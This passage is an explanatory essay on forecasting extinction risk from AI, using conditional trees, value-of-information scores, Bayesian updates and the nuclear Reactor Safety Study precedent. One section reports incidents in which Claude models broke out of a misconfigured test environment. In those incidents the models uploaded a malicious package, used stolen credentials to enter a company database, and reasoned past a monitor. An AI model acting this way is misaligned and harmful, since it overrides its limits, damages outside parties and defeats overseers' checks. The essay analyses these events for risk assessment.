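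The institute also compared participants' accuracy in predicting short-range events with their estimates of long-run risk, and so far the correlations are all close to zero. This weakens one of the arguments for deferring to the lower estimates, which was that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. But 38 questions, only some of them about AI, may be too few to reveal a modest link.

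More of the tournament's questions will be answered in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts' figure by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09.

### Finding early events that matter

An early node is worth checking only if its outcome would change someone's estimate of the final event. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such nodes by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Most of the experts were worried about AI, and 13 put the risk of extinction from it by 2100 above 10%.

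The interviewers first asked for each person's estimate of that risk. They then asked for events that would raise the estimate a lot and that the person thought at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030. Next, the person imagined that such an event had happened and named a second event for a later date, such as 2050, and then a third. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

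A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score. For example, one interviewee had suggested the arrival of advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware, in Carlsmith's sense. The writers asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed.

Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers to help choose a smaller set, on which the superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts also answered a few questions each. For an event c and extinction U, participants estimated P(c) and P(U | c). Together with their original P(U), these estimates determine P(U | not c).

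### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was by its value of information (VOI), which is the amount a person should expect to learn from the answer:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a move from an old probability p to a new probability q, it is:

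D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is zero if the estimate does not move. The researchers then divided the VOI by the largest value possible for that person, which is the VOI of a question whose answer would settle U completely. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the question should remove on average. Without this step, the questions would look less valuable for people who were already almost certain that extinction would not happen.

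The table applies the formula to two invented events, for someone who puts the final risk at 2.4%.

| | Probability of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate warning | 20% | 6% | 1.5% | **4.9%** |
| Dramatic warning | 0.1% | 60% | 2.3% | **1.4%** |

The dramatic warning would multiply the risk by 25, but it is so unlikely that the moderate one is worth more attention.

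The next table gives the five questions that the superforecasters found most informative, followed by the two that the experts did.

| Event | Superforecasters' probability | Effect on their risk estimate | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response proves ineffective | 6% | × 23 | **6.3%** | not asked |
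| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | × 13 | **3.6%** | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 33% | × 2.5 | **1.7%** | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 38% | × 2.4 | **1.6%** | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost | 39% | × 1.9 | **1.4%** | 0.2% |
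| By 2070, there is no aligned AGI | 34% | × 0.8 | 0.4% | **14.7%** |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 38% | × 1.3 | 0.5% | **10.2%** |

The figures are averages across people who disagreed widely, so multiplying a probability by the effect beside it would give a meaningless result. One superforecaster accounts for most of the score in the second row. This person thought the event 0.5% likely but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their total estimated risk came from futures in which the event happens. With so few participants, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

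The superforecasters found the interview questions about 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions about 2030 on forecasting websites. Two of the popular questions, about AI playing chess and making films, had almost no value for predicting extinction.

However, even the most informative question about 2030 would remove less than 4% of the average superforecaster's uncertainty and just over 1% of the average expert's. The experts expected to learn about nine times as much from questions about 2050 and 2070. People who disagree about existential risk today should therefore expect to still disagree in 2030, even if both sides update correctly.

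It can also be hard to tell whether an event should raise or lower the estimate. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 as it would be if they did not. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, and the reader saw no obvious reason why the first effect should be larger.

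### Updating a node

After an event, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a claim. The analyst converts the old probability to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the event is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The invented misalignment branch gives a 30% chance that capable autonomous AI would seek power against its operators. Suppose that some new evidence is three times as likely if it would as if it would not. The odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70, so the probability rises to about 56%. If the evidence has no bearing on the other steps, the branch becomes:

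0.8 × 0.5625 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%

The branch was 2.4% before, so it has grown by the same factor as the node. It has not tripled, because tripling the node's probability of 30% would bring it to 90%.

The same evidence may also bear on containment. Suppose the evidence is that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside computer. If the operators noticed only weeks later, the evidence might be twice as likely in power-seeking futures where containment eventually fails as in those where it holds. If they stopped the attempt within seconds, the evidence might be only half as likely.

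| What the evidence suggests about containment | AI seeks power | Containment fails | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 30% | 20% | **2.4%** |
| Nothing | 56% | 20% | **4.5%** |
| Failure is likelier | 56% | 33% | **7.5%** |
| Failure is less likely | 56% | 11% | **2.5%** |

In the last row, an alarming incident barely changes the total because it brings both bad news about the AI and good news about its operators.

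Analysts also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If four reports each had a likelihood ratio of three and were independent, the chance that AI seeks power would rise from 30% to 97%. If all four described the same underlying flaw, the correct figure could be little more than the 56% that one report would justify.

### What the evidence of 2026 changes

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security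 company's database.

Some of this looks like the instrumental convergence in Carlsmith's argument. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number to register an email address. But in these tests the models were asked to hack, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. A model that doesn't seek lasting power might well have done the same, so the likelihood ratio for the power-seeking node is probably smaller than it seems from the headlines.

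The incidents provide more direct evidence about alignment and containment. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting signs that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their task. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One incident took place in January, and the company did not find it until August. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case when Anthropic tried it out, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

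Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behavior, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Someone who thinks developers learn quickly from failures could reasonably lower their estimate of the chance that containment fails, while someone who thinks each new generation of AI brings new kinds of failure could raise it. Either way, the four incidents are not four independent pieces of evidence, because the same outside partner built all the tests.

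In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this at face value. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. An analyst who updated a tree in July would have had to revise it again in September. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions and evidence behind each number, which would make such corrections easier.

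METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concerns an earlier step, how soon highly capable AI will arrive. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's AI is improving on well-specified tests very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI now helps with the research.

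This should raise the probability at the first node of a tree with a deadline, but that probability is often already high. In the invented branch it is 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase the total only from 2.4% to 3%. Any larger effect has to come through the later steps. Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, notice warnings and pass laws, though AI might also speed up safety research. METR's estimate does not show how these effects balance out. Outsiders also cannot fully judge the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that the material could help competitors.

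The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group pushed its dates back in December 2025, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in the summer, before the larger change in November.

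Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but if they expect the next revision to bring the date closer, they should already have moved it. Three moves in the same direction within a year are a mild sign that the group updated too slowly, and Mowshowitz complains that many people could have made the November update months earlier. Analysts should not count METR's report and the new forecast as separate evidence, since the forecasters were responding largely to the report.

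Some of these forecasts will be hard to score even after their dates have passed. The group defines an automated coder by whether a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No company is likely to face that choice, so people will have to argue about what it would have done. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He gave a deadline but no numerical probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his forecast.

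### The reactor precedent

Nuclear engineers have had 50 years to compare the tree-based estimates in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* with events. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance that an accident at any of 100 American reactors would kill at least 1,000 people at about 1 in a million per year.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the study. The group approved of fault trees and event trees and thought regulators should use them more. It also found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

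Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the emergency water supply. Much of the earlier public discussion had been about large pipes bursting, but the study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Its trees had included the right kind of accident, although nobody could then vouch for the study's probabilities.

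The later record allows a rough test of the core-melt figure. The world's commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years since 1975, so the figure implies about one melt. Five reactors have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the average were one accident, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The figure was therefore probably too low for the world, perhaps by a factor of three to five. But the study examined only two American plants, and the reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the study was right, there would be a chance of about 22% of at least one melt in that time.

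At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three reactors that melted down. Because the meltdowns shared a cause, an analyst who counted them as three independent failures would judge the study too harshly.

The estimate for 1,000 deaths remains untested. Even if the true probability were 100 times as high, or 1 in 10,000 per year, there would be a 99.5% chance of no such accident in 50 years. Half a century of experience has therefore tested an intermediate node of the tree but barely tested its end. Trees about AI will probably have the same problem, with less data on the intermediate nodes and technology that changes much faster.

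### Unvalidated and uninformative estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the comparison with other fields does not hold for AI. In October 2026 they reissued their 2024 essay with a new preface, in which they complain that P(doom) figures "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They describe three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic, and argue that none works for AI.

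A forecaster might estimate probabilities from past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers never know exactly which drivers to compare a customer with, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of drivers might change the estimate by only about 20%. People have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animals, the effects of AI with those of the industrial revolution, and AI disasters with past accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the central questions.

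The forecaster might also calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists understand how asteroids move and have observed many of them. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a skeptic to accept someone else's. They think this matters most when a policy places heavy burdens on some people and not others. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, since the companies and researchers harmed by the restriction can fairly ask for better evidence than a guess.

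One reply is that a tree needs past cases only for its individual steps. Philip Tetlock, who helped found the study of superforecasters, defends a similar approach to forecasting politics. Greece had never left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still compare that possibility with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. This reply only partly succeeds, because forecasters can learn little from past cases about whether a superhuman system would seek power.

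An estimate can be informative even if it hasn't been validated. Validating it means showing that events given such probabilities happen about that often, whereas an estimate is informative if learning it gives people reason to change their beliefs or decisions. The *Reactor Safety Study* was unvalidated in 1978, but an engineer who read it closely would have had good reason to worry about small leaks. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. Where it rains on half of all days, daily forecasts of a 50% chance of rain are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

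A fair way to test whether an estimate carries information is to ask whether different evidence would have changed it. The biosecurity forecasters who lowered their figure after the laboratory trial, and who said in advance how other results would change it, pass this test to some extent. Someone who has repeated "10%" for years, whatever happened in AI, fails it. An estimate can pass and still be inaccurate, so passing only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. They are right that most published figures come without the reasoning a reader would need to apply the test.

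How much accuracy a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and the government considers it worth the cost if it lowers that risk by at least 0.02 percentage points. The safeguard is then justified if the risk is at least 0.2%. The median superforecaster and the median expert in the 2022 tournament both put the risk at least that high, so the government can act without knowing which of them is right. If the safeguard were more expensive and had to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the risk would have to be at least 1%. The median expert's estimate is above that threshold and the median superforecaster's is below it, so the government would have to choose between two estimates that nobody has validated.
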